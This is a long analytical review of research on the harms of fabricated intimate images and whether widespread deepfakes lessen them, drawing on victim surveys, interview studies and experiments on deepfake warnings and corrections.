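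Keren-Paz's legal argument does not establish how much harm fakes do, because courts often presume injury to dignity and award damages without proof of it. He relies instead on the premise that fakes do as much harm as genuine leaks, and much of his support comes from surveys of public attitudes. These surveys show that people condemn both, but they do not measure what victims go through. His example of a known fake is a 2015 leaflet that showed Ayelet Shaked, then a member of Israel's parliament, half-dressed and implied that she was a whore. He argues that the leaflet's suggestion of fascism was fair comment, however vile, while the sexual attack was unfair because it used her sex against her. But he acknowledges that the leaflet does not seem to have damaged her career, and she became a minister a few months later. He calls the case atypical because no wave of harassment followed.

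### Drawings and fantasies

People already tolerate many depictions made without the subject's permission. Cartoonists draw politicians naked, and hardly anyone thinks a private sexual fantasy requires permission. Someone who thinks saturation reduces the harm can therefore extend Crippen's comparison with painting to argue that a fake nobody believes should do no more harm than a crude drawing.

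Kirkpatrick replies that a drawing and a deepfake differ in kind. An artist interprets a person through skill and judgement, whereas deepfake software uses data from the person's face to manufacture a performance. Unlike a fantasy, a deepfake also exists outside the mind. He therefore allows a caricature of a politician, a realistic oil painting of a celebrity and a fantasy someone has while looking at a yearbook photo.

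This may identify a wrong, but it is a poor guide to harm. Suppose a man paints a photorealistic nude of a colleague by hand and hangs it in the office. The painting seems permissible under Kirkpatrick's test, yet she would probably be about as upset as if he had used an app. Benn's test treats the painting and the app image more alike, at least if he worked from a photograph of her, but it also rules out some drawings that people now tolerate.

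Keren-Paz has a better answer for the critics. He accepts the comparison with fantasy, which is why he would exempt images that the maker keeps to himself. A man who fantasises about a colleague does not harm her, but if he tells her or someone else at work, he may well harm her, even though nobody believes anything false as a result. Sharing a fake is like announcing a fantasy, which people do not tolerate. Drawings are similar. The public accepts cartoons of presidents, but a pupil who passes round a nude sketch of a classmate is bullying her, even though everyone knows it is only a sketch. These comparisons support the saturation hypothesis for private images and perhaps for political satire, but much less for images that circulate among people who know the victim.

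### Whether the distress could fade

Defenders can still say that the remaining distress depends on norms, which change. The critics partly agree. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, attribute the harm's seriousness partly to sexual double standards, by which people judge women more harshly than men for the same behaviour. If those standards weakened, the same picture should hurt less, whether or not anyone believed it.

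Critics reply that shame is only part of what victims feel. Kirkpatrick thinks a pornographic actor would still have a complaint, even though the original scene is already public and the actor has no secret to protect. Rini and Cohen quote a retired performer, Alia James, who found the early face-swapped videos "really disturbing" and disrespectful to both the performers and the actresses. She was talking about other women's images, so this is slight evidence, but it suggests that someone who is not embarrassed by pornography can still object to this use of it.

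Norms could also change in the wrong direction. McGlynn (2024) warns in *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a briefing for a British bill, that a lack of punishment could make the abuse seem normal and acceptable. People might get used to men making these pictures long before they stop judging the women in them. A woman might also feel and report less distress only because she no longer expects anyone to respect her wishes, and it would be odd to call that an improvement.

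A defender could correctly reply that expectations about consent can change too, but that is a different argument from the one about disbelief. People can learn within a few years that pictures are easy to fake, but most of the harm would remain until their attitudes to sex, shame and consent also changed.

### Questions of fact

No evidence will settle whether a secret fake wrongs someone. The dispute about harm, however, turns on several things that researchers could find out.

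The saturation hypothesis holds only if little of the harm occurs when viewers disbelieve the image, and if they stop judging a woman once they disbelieve it. If the critics are right, a victim could be badly distressed even if she were sure that nobody believed the image, and how badly would depend on whether she felt used, frightened or merely misrepresented. People who knew it was fake might also keep laughing at her or asking her about it, at least until such images became common.

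The two sides also disagree about how the spread of synthetic media affects fear and norms. If women fear these pictures mainly because others might believe them, fear should decline as fakes become familiar, but if they fear the men who make them, it should rise with the number of makers. Familiarity could also make people more relaxed about nudity, or about the abuse.

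## What people who have been targeted say hurt them

The most direct test of the saturation hypothesis would be to ask victims whether people around them thought the image was real, and to compare those who say yes with those who say no. Researchers have rarely done this. They usually ask victims what happened afterwards and how it made them feel, so anyone testing the hypothesis has to judge which of those effects would have occurred if everybody had known the image was fake.

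### What the surveys measure

The broadest evidence on fabricated images in particular comes from the RMIT-led survey of 2026, in which almost 87 percent of victims named at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. That is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the share who name at least one effect rises with every effect the researchers ask about. Suppose a questionnaire lists ten effects, and each happened to 18 percent of victims independently of the others. The share with at least one would be

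1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 0.86

or about 86 percent, although each single effect would be fairly uncommon. In reality effects tend to come together, since someone who loses a job usually loses money and sleep too, so this only illustrates the arithmetic. The 87 percent also gives a bad week the same weight as a ruined career. Still, it is hard to square with the idea that victims already shrug these images off.

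The categories also do not separate harms that depend on people believing the image from harms that do not. A woman's work may suffer because her manager thinks the picture is real, because colleagues keep sharing a picture they know is fake, or because she is too anxious to concentrate. Disbelief would prevent only the first of these.

Fewer women than men in the survey reported the abuse, but the women reported worse reactions, including damage to their mental and physical health, according to Xinhua. Earlier research on image-based sexual abuse of all kinds has mostly found the same pattern. Umbach and colleagues found in their 2023 survey of ten countries that men and women had experienced it at the same rate but women reported greater harm. In one older study they review, victims' psychological wellbeing differed from that of other people of the same sex among women but not among men.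 But in another, men whose images someone had shared were over five times as likely as other men to show general signs of mental illness, while women were a little over twice as likely, although only the women showed more depression and anxiety.

The gap between men and women is ambiguous evidence about what hurts. Döring and Le attribute it to sexual double standards. In their view, a fabricated sexual image triggers the shaming and ostracism that already threaten women who seem sexually active, and men face nothing equivalent. If that is the main reason, disbelief in the image might remove much of the gap, at least where people shame the woman because they think it shows something she did. But women's greater fear for their safety is about what the perpetrator might do next, which disbelief would not change. In an earlier survey of 957 victims that Henry led in Australia, New Zealand and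 Britain, women were more likely than men to report worry about their reputation and also about their safety.

If 10.2 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women are victims, there are about 2.7 male victims for every female one. Women would then bear more of the total harm only if the average female victim were harmed more than about 2.7 times as much as the average male victim.

Some victims report little or no harm. About 13 percent of those in the 2026 survey named no effect. In Henry's earlier survey, 38.9 percent felt neutral or positive about their most significant experience of image-based sexual abuse, saying they were fine with it, flattered or amused. The other 61.1 percent felt embarrassed, ashamed, frightened or something similar. These figures don't show that fakes hurt more people than real images do, because Henry's survey measured feelings and the 2026 survey counted effects.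 Widespread synthetic media can do little to reduce harm for victims who report little of it, so it is more important to know what harms the others.

### Which effects need a believer

Researchers have documented the effects of image-based sexual abuse fairly thoroughly. The systematic review *Outcomes of image based sexual abuse among young people* lists social effects such as bullying, ostracism, lost relationships and damaged reputation, and practical ones such as moving school, moving house and losing a job. The interview studies that Umbach and colleagues review add self-blame, loss of control, constant watchfulness and fear that the abuse will happen again. Most of this research concerns real images, so it shows what can follow the abuse but not how often each effect follows a fake. The table below gives a rough judgement about each effect.

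| Reported effect | What would happen if nobody believed the image |
|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | Most of it would go, unless viewers judge the person anyway |
| Losing a job or changing school | It would not happen where the decision rested on the image being real, but a victim might still leave to escape harassment |
| Lost relationships | A partner would not leave over a supposed affair, but a friendship with the person who made the image would still end |
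| Bullying and harassment | Most would remain, because people can taunt someone with an obvious fake |
| Betrayal and anger | They would remain |
| Loss of control, watchfulness, fear of repetition | They would remain, and the fear might grow as fakes became more common |
| Depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress | It depends on which of the other effects caused them |

More kinds of effect would remain than disappear, but some matter more than others, and a lost career may outweigh several of the rest together. Depression and anxiety, in the last row, make the question hardest to settle. They are among the effects that researchers measure best, but a researcher cannot tell from a depression score whether a person is depressed because her neighbours believed a picture or because a friend made it.

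### Fear that other people will believe it

Some of the clearest accounts of belief-dependent harm come from Bangladesh. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals, charity workers and homemakers. The researchers chose participants for variety, asked them to suggest others, and interviewed each woman in Bengali for 30 to 45 minutes. They did not specifically recruit victims, so much of what the women described is what they expected to happen to them.

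The women most feared that a fake would spread quickly and that people would accept it as evidence. A charity worker who had travelled round the country said that most people there did not know such images could exist. Another participant did know, but said she could not tell which pictures online were edited and had never heard of a way to check. This is far from a society where everyone knows about fakes, so even someone who believes that widespread synthetic media reduces the harm would expect these women to be afraid. Their fear does not show that women would still be afraid if everyone knew.

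A 23-year-old student in Rajshahi, whom the researchers call Riya, was outspoken and well known on campus. In her final year, some of her peers altered sexually explicit images to show her face and circulated them. The images reached her friends and relatives. People pressured her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. Sultana and colleagues do not record whether her mother or the people who pressured her thought the images were real. Both reactions make sense either way. A mother who is certain that her daughter did nothing may still want her away from the people who did this, and from the gossip.

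Worry about an image can also last for years. For *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation*, Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2024) questioned 154 people aged 18 to 28 who had taken part in an earlier national survey in the United States. They asked about 189 incidents in which someone had abused or exploited the respondents through images when they were children. In 26 percent of the incidents, about 49, the respondent was still highly concerned that others would come across the images.

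The study does not separate fakes from real images, and the people targeted probably worry about different things in each case. A woman whose real picture is circulating may dread strangers seeing her body, and she would not regain her privacy if they doubted the picture was real. If the picture is fake, she has more to fear from people recognising her and believing it, so widespread synthetic media should help her more. How much more would depend on whether she minded strangers looking at a false picture of her, as critics of the hypothesis think many women would.

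### Distress that disbelief would not relieve

In the ten-country survey, most victims of image-based sexual abuse said a current or former partner was responsible. That gives victims a reason for distress that doesn't depend on an audience. One earlier study that Umbach and colleagues review found that betrayal, anger and concern were among the main emotions victims reported.

The same can happen with fakes, and can reach people who do not appear in them. Döring and Le quote a Reddit user who had discovered two months earlier that her boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of her friends and family. She could stop trusting him, and her friends could feel uneasy about the time they had spent with him, even if nobody believed the images were real. The quotation comes from a study of 134 Reddit posts by perpetrators, victims and bystanders, published between 2017 and 2025. Some victims described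 one incident, and others described repeated abuse over a long period. People who post because they need help are likely to be more distressed than other victims, so the posts show what forms distress can take but not how common it is.

Based on interviews with victims and perpetrators, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* puts prevention first. It argues that criminal law is not enough and that countries should cooperate to regulate the availability of deepfake tools, as well as searches and advertisements for them. These measures would make the images harder to produce, whatever viewers think of them.

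### Three cases in which the truth was no secret

Caitlin Roper, an activist from Perth, belongs to Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls. After the group asked payment companies to put pressure on online shops that sold video games with rape and incest themes, the shops removed hundreds of games. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes the eight months of abuse Roper then received from angry gamers. They put her face into a pornographic video and into pictures of her being tortured and killed. They also sent her photographs of weapons with descriptions of how they would use them on her. Someone published the home addresses and phone numbers of Roper and her colleagues, and she says someone offered a bounty.

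The pictures of her death were obviously fake, since she was alive to receive them. That did not make them less frightening, because they showed her what the senders said they wanted to do. It is harder to say how much fear the images added, since death threats from people who know where she lives would terrify most women even without pictures. But public knowledge that such images are easy to fake could not have removed much of the fear they did add.

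Readers of the leaflet about the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked, which Keren-Paz discusses, could also tell that the picture was fake, but no wave of harassment followed. It was a crude insult, while the other woman faced eight months of intimidation. The difference seems to lie mostly in what else the perpetrators did and whether they kept doing it. Both women were also used to public hostility and had supportive colleagues. A 15-year-old with a fake going round her school may not have those advantages.

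One of the Bangladeshi women described a different sort of case. She and a former boyfriend had used an app to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After they had separated and she had married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She felt humiliated and was terrified that it would end in divorce. These were not fabricated intimate images in the strict sense, because she had agreed to make them, though not to share them. But they show a limit to denial. Even if she truthfully told her husband that software had produced the videos, he would still know that she had once wanted to make them with another man. A synthetic image can convey true information, and a jealous husband may care more about that than about how the image was made.

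### When institutions add to the harm

A school or employer's response to a fake can hurt the victim more than the image did. Riya came under pressure to resign from her student organisations, and the researchers mention no investigation into who had altered the pictures. An organisation may press a victim to leave because that is quicker than finding and disciplining whoever made the image, and because it ends the talk sooner. If Riya was pressured for reasons like these, it would not have mattered whether anyone believed the images.

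Many victims never report the abuse to an institution. In the ten-country survey, 38.8 percent of victims of image-based sexual abuse had reported it somewhere, counting reports to online platforms. Another 14.3 percent had told someone without making a report, 30.9 percent had told nobody, and the rest did not answer. In an older study that Umbach and colleagues review, about 73 percent had not turned to anyone for help. Common reasons were embarrassment, fear, lack of time, and not having been bothered by it.

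In a national Australian study from 2021, cited in research published by ICMEC Australia, 64.3 percent of people who had sexual images shared without consent before they were 18 told somebody, and friends were the most common first choice. This matters as fakes become widespread because teenagers are probably among the first to learn how easy they are to make. If a girl's friends know that, she may get sympathy quickly, while her school and parents are still wondering whether the picture is real.

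Riya considered going to the police but decided against it because she did not think they could find the people responsible and feared that a complaint would attract the media and provoke retaliation. Several other women had similarly low expectations. Most did not know which laws applied, and one thought there were none.

Disbelief in an image could make official help harder to get. A police officer who knows a picture is fake may decide that nothing serious has happened, though one who thinks it is real may treat the victim as immoral. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues) reviews research in which victims of image-based sexual abuse report that other people already doubt how distressed they are. If most people accepted Wells's view that a shrug is the fitting response, a distressed victim might have more trouble getting her complaint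 taken seriously.

### Blame without belief

Sultana and colleagues conclude that women were more likely than men to face blame and social penalties "even when content was known to be fake". If that is right, it counts directly against the saturation hypothesis. But the interviews they quote support the conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. One participant said that when a deepfake of a girl spreads, everyone immediately thinks she must be "bad", whereas they would excuse a boy. People might think this because they believe the video is real, in which case the harm would depend on that belief.

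A remark about the police is better evidence. One woman said that when someone reports a fake video of herself, officers look at her as though it were her fault, and sometimes ask why she put her photos on social media. That question makes sense only if the officer accepts that the video is fake and blames her for supplying the photos. This is one woman's general description, perhaps second-hand, so it cannot show how often officers react this way, but it does identify a kind of blame that doesn't depend on believing the video is real.

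Saturation could make this kind of blame more common. Once everybody knows that one ordinary photograph is enough to make a fake, posting one may begin to look like a risk that a careful woman would avoid. Some participants already seemed to think this way. One, whose photographs were on her own website, said she was breaching her privacy "with my own hands". Another knew the risk but kept posting travel pictures because she did not want to give up something she loved.

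Taboos can also keep a victim from denying the picture. Defenders of the hypothesis assume that she can deny it and that, under saturation, people will believe her. A participant in the Bangladeshi study said she could not imagine raising such a subject with her parents, because people there do not discuss sex with their elders. A woman in her position would have to wait for someone else to say that the picture was fake. Common knowledge might partly solve this, since parents who had heard about fakes from neighbours or television would not need their daughter to explain. But the taboo also discourages the open discussion of fabricated sexual images that would spread this knowledge.

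Where sexual reputation carries heavier penalties, the hypothesis faces more obstacles, but victims would also gain more if it held. A woman whose family would disown her if they thought a picture was real has far more to gain from disbelief than one whose family would be embarrassed for a month. Victims of genuine leaks would also gain more, because they could claim the pictures were fake. But disbelief has to be nearly complete. If relatives react in proportion to the chance that a picture is real, a 5 percent chance of a penalty twenty times as severe is as bad, on average, as the certainty of the ordinary penalty. And relatives who care mainly about what the neighbours will say may impose the whole penalty even if they fully believe her denial.

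All the participants had some access to the internet, so the study may miss women in more remote areas, where awareness of fakes is probably lower. It also covers only Bangladesh, where families differ, and the interviews do not show how a typical family would react.

### Why the share is hard to pin down

To estimate how much of the harm depends on people believing the images are real, researchers would need to ask victims of fabricated images and victims of genuine leaks the same questions in one study. Existing research that could supply this comparison was designed for other purposes. The survey of Australian adolescents published by ICMEC Australia covers abuse with and without AI, but it does not report the effects on victims. Its six subjects include prevalence, disclosure and help-seeking.

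A larger American study, *Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (2025), comes closer to measuring effects. It covers 6,204 people aged 18 to 28, of whom 2,833 had experienced such abuse, and examines whether the type and duration of the abuse changed how severe the impact felt in young adulthood. Even a clear difference between types would be hard to interpret. A victim of a genuine leak has usually lost privacy as well as reputation, often through someone she trusted with the picture, so she might be worse off than the victim of a fake for reasons unrelated to whether people believed the image. Isolating the effect of belief would require comparing victims of fakes whose friends and employers believed the image with those whose friends and employers did not.

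Victims also differ from other people before the abuse begins. In the 2026 survey, younger people and people with disabilities reported AI-generated abuse more often, according to The Queenslander. Poor health could therefore explain part of any difference between victims and everyone else. An earlier three-country study found that people whose images someone had digitally altered were also at risk of several other kinds of victimisation. If a woman's former partner has also stalked her, she may not be able to tell a researcher how much of her fear comes from the fake.

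The samples are probably biased in both directions. People who volunteer for interviews or write about their case online are likely to be among the worst affected, which exaggerates the average harm. Surveys of the general population avoid much of that bias, but they miss victims who never learned that an image exists. Those victims cannot have felt violated or afraid, but some may have lost a job or a friend over the image, and all of that harm would be belief-dependent.

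The other gap is that almost all of these studies question people only once, often about events from years earlier, when fewer of their acquaintances had heard of deepfakes. Hardly any research has followed the same victims over time to see whether their distress fades once the people around them understand that the image is fake. Someone who felt ruined in the first week might feel much better after a month in which every friend took her side, or their support might make little difference because she still did not know who made the image.

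## Whether knowing an image is fake protects the person shown

Widespread synthetic media can protect a woman from a fake intimate image only if viewers who disbelieve the image also stop holding it against her. Psychologists have tested something close to this by showing people a fake video, telling them it is fake, and asking what they think of the person it discredits. Viewers who knew the video was fake usually judged the person less harshly than viewers who did not, but still more harshly than people who had seen no fake. The remaining damage varied a good deal between studies, and very few of the fakes were sexual.

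### Why a correction can fail

Researchers first studied the continued influence effect with written stories. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment, in which participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause, a later one withdraws it, and participants then answer questions about what happened. In the best-known version, which the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, the event is a warehouse fire. Participants first read that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard was empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. Participants mentioned them much less if they had also read about another cause, such as arson.

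One explanation for the arson result is that people want a complete story. Without the paint, the fire has no cause, which is uncomfortable, so people keep using the cause they were given until they get a better one. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) favour this account in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. On this view, a correction should work well for a fabricated nude, because the picture rarely explains anything people need explained. The exception is a picture that seemed to explain something people were already wondering about, such as a sudden divorce.

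Other psychologists point to memory. People store both the false detail and the correction, but the false detail is often more vivid and comes to mind first. On this view, a correction should work badly for a fake nude, because people will remember the picture far better than the label underneath it.

People may also distrust the correction. If this is the main obstacle, a denial from the woman shown should persuade people much less than the same statement from someone with nothing at stake, because she has an obvious reason to say the picture is fake.

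False information seems to have only a small effect, on average, after it is corrected. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with about 6,500 participants and found that false information still had a slight influence after correction, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times and when the correction came late. Both are common with images that circulate online.

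### Feelings that outlast a belief

People can stop believing a damaging claim about someone and still think less of that person. The political scientist Emily Thorson called this a "belief echo" in a 2016 article of that name. In three experiments, people read a damaging claim about a political candidate and then a correction, which they accepted. Their opinion of the candidate stayed lower than that of people who had never seen the claim, even when the correction followed immediately. Thorson thought this could happen automatically, because people don't adjust their initial bad feeling, or through reasoning. For example, a voter might decide that one accusation was false but still suspect that a candidate who attracts accusations has something to hide.

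Later studies disagree about whether a withdrawn accusation still affects people's opinion of the accused. Mickelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, report that some experiments find an effect and others find none. They suggest that an accusation may continue to affect opinion only when it fits with the other things people know about the person. In many experiments it could not fit, because participants read a list of unrelated facts about a stranger.

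If that is right, the same fake could do lasting damage to one woman and hardly any to another. If classmates already gossip about a girl's boyfriends, a fake nude fits the story they tell about her, which it would not do for a girl nobody gossips about. Knowing the image is fake would then do the least to protect people who already have the worst reputations.

### A fake confession with a warning on it

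*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) is the most careful test with deepfakes. Earlier researchers had mostly used satirical deepfakes that participants might already have seen. They had also compared people who got a warning with people who did not, but had no third group that never saw the fake, so they could not tell how much it still damaged viewers' judgments of the person after a warning.

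In Clark and Lewandowsky's first two experiments, Americans recruited online read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official. They then watched a minute of footage in which he appeared to admit, on a hidden camera in a bar, that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the fake by filming one actor and using face-swapping software to give him another actor's face. For the control group, they covered the incriminating words in the original film with the noise of a slot machine.

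Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The researchers labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", the sensible answer for somebody with no evidence. Participants also explained their answers in their own words, so the researchers could count those who thought Carter guilty because of what the video showed.

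The first experiment had 175 participants in two groups. Before watching the fake, one group read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". That group rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, against −0.40 in the control group. They rated his unsuitability for a public post at 1.45, against 0.13. Of the questions in these experiments, the one about a public post comes closest to the harm a teacher suffers when her school's governors see a fabricated intimate image of her.

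The second experiment had 275 participants in seven groups. Six groups saw either a real or a fake video, with no warning, a general warning or a specific one. The seventh group saw the control film. The general warning read, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos".

The researchers changed almost everything else for the third experiment. They recruited 223 people in Britain and showed them Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing to her followers that somebody had seen her eating meat. The fake was made with generative AI trained on a three-minute clip of the actor telling an unrelated story. There was no control film.

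| Share who judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fake bribery confession | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, fake bribery confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 3, fake confession to eating meat | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Control film with the words covered | 12.0% (experiment 1), 10.4% (experiment 2) | not tested | not tested |

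About half of the people who had just read that a video was fake still used it to judge the person shown guilty. This held for a middle-aged official and a young woman, for a crime and a lapse of principle, and for two ways of making the fake.

Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who read a warning and then said that the video was a deepfake. Of these people, 53.8 percent still relied on the video to find Carter guilty in the first experiment, 44.7 percent in the second, and 50 percent in the third. Clark and Lewandowsky take this to mean that the video influenced people who knew it was fake.

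That is probably too strong, because some of what looks like continued influence could be ordinary uncertainty. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the written answers. If they did the same in choosing this group, it includes people who only leaned towards thinking the video was fake. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance that the video is real can reasonably answer "maybe guilty".

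Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise another difficulty. Carter is fictional and the video was fake within the fiction, so participants might have treated it as the only available account of what happened in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that cinema audiences readily judge characters they know are invented, and that no participant's written answer showed confusion on this point. The comparison with cinema does not help their case much, because what the camera shows in a film is what happened in the story. If participants watched the confession that way, they were following a plot, which people do not do when they see a fake picture of a real colleague.

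The participants also relied more on what they saw than on the warning. Among those who thought the video was fake, between 62 and 80 percent cited something in it, such as a visual flaw, while 20 to 43 percent cited the warning. The data come from late 2022 to autumn 2024. Newer fakes have fewer flaws, so viewers now have to rely more on warnings, denials or their general knowledge that fakes exist.

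### The general warning and saturation

When fake images are widespread, nobody will reliably label each picture, so people will know only that any picture may be fake. Participants in the second experiment learned almost exactly this from the general warning, which makes their situation the closest laboratory match to those conditions.

The result gives the saturation hypothesis some support. The general warning did not persuade people that this video was fake. They rated its fakeness at 0.18, much the same as the 0.27 from people who got no warning. But their rating of Carter's guilt dropped from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as far as the 0.62 that followed the specific warning. A reminder that fakes exist made people more reluctant to judge him guilty, even without proof about the video itself. It also lowered guilt ratings for the man in the real video, so this kind of doubt may extend to victims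 of genuine leaks.

Critics of the hypothesis can point to the 62.5 percent who still found Carter guilty because of what they saw, despite a general warning. About 10 percent of the control group found Carter guilty without hearing the confession, so the unlabelled fake added about 76 percentage points. The general warning reduced that increase by 24 points, or roughly a third, and the specific warning reduced it by 39, or roughly half.

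The general warning did better when measured by the average rating. The unlabelled fake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's, and the general warning removed 1.41 of those points, or 58 percent. The two measures differ because the warning made many people less sure of their verdict without making them change it. A friend can trust the victim more or less, so making the friend less sure of the victim's guilt helps somewhat. But a headteacher who acts on any serious suspicion may still dismiss the victim.

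These figures allow a rough estimate of how much saturation might reduce harm. Suppose that 60 percent of a victim's harm depends on people believing the image is real, and that saturation reduces that share as much as the general warning reduced the damage to Carter. Saturation would then remove between 19 and 35 percent of her total harm, depending on the measure. Even on the measure that gives the larger reduction, saturation would remove half of the harm only if more than 86 percent of it depended on belief.

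The comparison could understate the effect that the hypothesis predicts. A one-sentence warning that fakes exist is a weak substitute for years of seeing fakes of people one knows. Once fakes greatly outnumber real images, viewers will have reason to believe the stronger claim that most such images are fake. But the comparison could overstate the effect, because participants read the warning seconds before they watched, and nobody gets a reminder like that when a picture arrives in a group chat. Each participant also read it alone, and a private warning does not help the teacher whose governors are worried about what the parents think.

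The groups were also small. Forty people saw the fake with the general warning and 34 with the specific one. The gap between 62.5 and 47.1 percent has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop from 86.5 to 62.5 percent is less likely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, on the assumption that informed viewers can disregard them. Since many viewers did not, Clark and Lewandowsky think governments should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes as well. They also advise against general warnings, which they fear will make people cynical about all video. Defenders of saturation hope for that cynicism because it would benefit a woman whose picture has leaked.

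### An accusation from a woman who did not exist

Clark and Lewandowsky then joined Spearing's team for a larger follow-up, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run that had badly injured a mother. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast in which a woman says she saw the driver and identifies him as the local politician Christian Whittaker. Some first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The control group read only the briefing.

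Participants who got the warning were again less inclined to blame Whittaker than those who did not, but more inclined than the control group. With samples this large, the remaining difference from the control group is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also tried to weaken the video by making the witness less believable. In the first experiment she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. The Indian-accented version was more convincing, perhaps because British listeners notice odd synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

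In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Guilt ratings depended more on this introduction than on the warning, even though the character of the person in a fake video should make no difference to whether Whittaker did anything. The warning said only "likely", so some participants may reasonably have thought a real doctor might have spoken. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect that the respected doctor had without a warning.

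Something similar could happen to women in fabricated images, although nobody has tested it. Viewers who hear that a picture is probably fake may judge the woman by what they already think of her, and excuse a well-liked colleague sooner than a disliked one.

Spearing and colleagues had some reason to be surprised by their result, since corrections often clear a person's name completely. They suggest that the crash in their experiment left people wanting a culprit, and Whittaker was the only candidate. This matches the explanation of the warehouse fire. It also makes the experiment a poor guide to fake nudes in one respect, because people who see one have no crash or fire to explain.

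Whittaker does not appear in the video used to accuse him, either. His position is closer to that of a married man named in the caption of a fake sex tape as the woman's partner than to that of the woman shown.

### Politicians whom viewers doubted and still marked down

In several other experiments, people found a video unconvincing but still thought less of the politician in it. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview about Christian values. Others saw the same interview with a false caption, a version edited with simple tools, or a deepfake in which she appeared to say that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome.

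The deepfake was the least convincing of the four versions. Viewers rated its credibility at 2.37 out of 7, compared with 3.78 for the real interview. It was also the only version that clearly hurt her. Viewers of the deepfake rated her integrity at 3.54, compared with 4.06 among viewers of the real interview.

Nobody had told these viewers that the clip was fake, however, and they were more likely than viewers of the real interview to think that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees. A viewer could decide that the recording looked wrong and still conclude that it was the sort of thing she would say. Similarly, a man could accept that a nude of his colleague is fake but come away thinking of that colleague as someone who might send one.

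*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found a deepfake of a leading Democrat more credible when the politician said something plausible, but implausible deepfakes did more damage. That damage could still come entirely from viewers who believed the video, so the result doesn't establish that fakes do harm without being believed. Suppose 60 percent of viewers believe a mild fake and each believer lowers their rating of the politician by 2 points, for an average loss of 1.2 points. If only 20 percent believe an outrageous fake but each lowers their rating by 10 points, the average loss is 2 points. Sexual images are outrageous in this sense, so a small minority of believers could account for a lot of harm.

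Viewers might also give a video a low credibility score because they think the politician said the words but did not mean them. An average score does not separate these viewers from those who recognized the video as fake.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers et al., 2026) followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), American participants saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe, but their opinion of both politicians still dropped. The drop was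 largest among supporters, partly because opponents already had a low opinion of them.

Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. They became even less likely to believe the footage, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. Others had read general advice beforehand on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news, which made almost no measurable difference. The advice was a second test of something like saturation, with a much less encouraging result than Clark and Lewandowsky's. General advice on news may be too vague to remind viewers that the politician might not have said those words, a possibility stated plainly in the shorter warning.

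Most of the damage had gone by the end of the week, which is somewhat encouraging for victims. But each participant saw the video only once or twice in an experiment and then went back to ordinary life, and a second viewing made the damage worse among the Americans. Viewers also had an existing opinion of Pelosi to return to, based on decades of other information about her. An employer who searches for an applicant's name and finds a fake nude may know nothing else about her, and may decide whether to hire her within the week.

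### A case in which fact-checks worked

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found corrections much more effective. In an experiment with 2,085 people, she used fake videos that implicated an innocent, fictitious politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially harmed people's attitudes and emotions toward the politician and their willingness to vote for the politician, and it made no difference whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. A journalist's fact-check then greatly reduced the damage, and in some cases removed it.

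Text-only fakes did no such damage in Dan's experiment. Crippen thinks the story about him in the school newspaper did little harm because nobody believed it, but the lack of pictures may also have been a reason.

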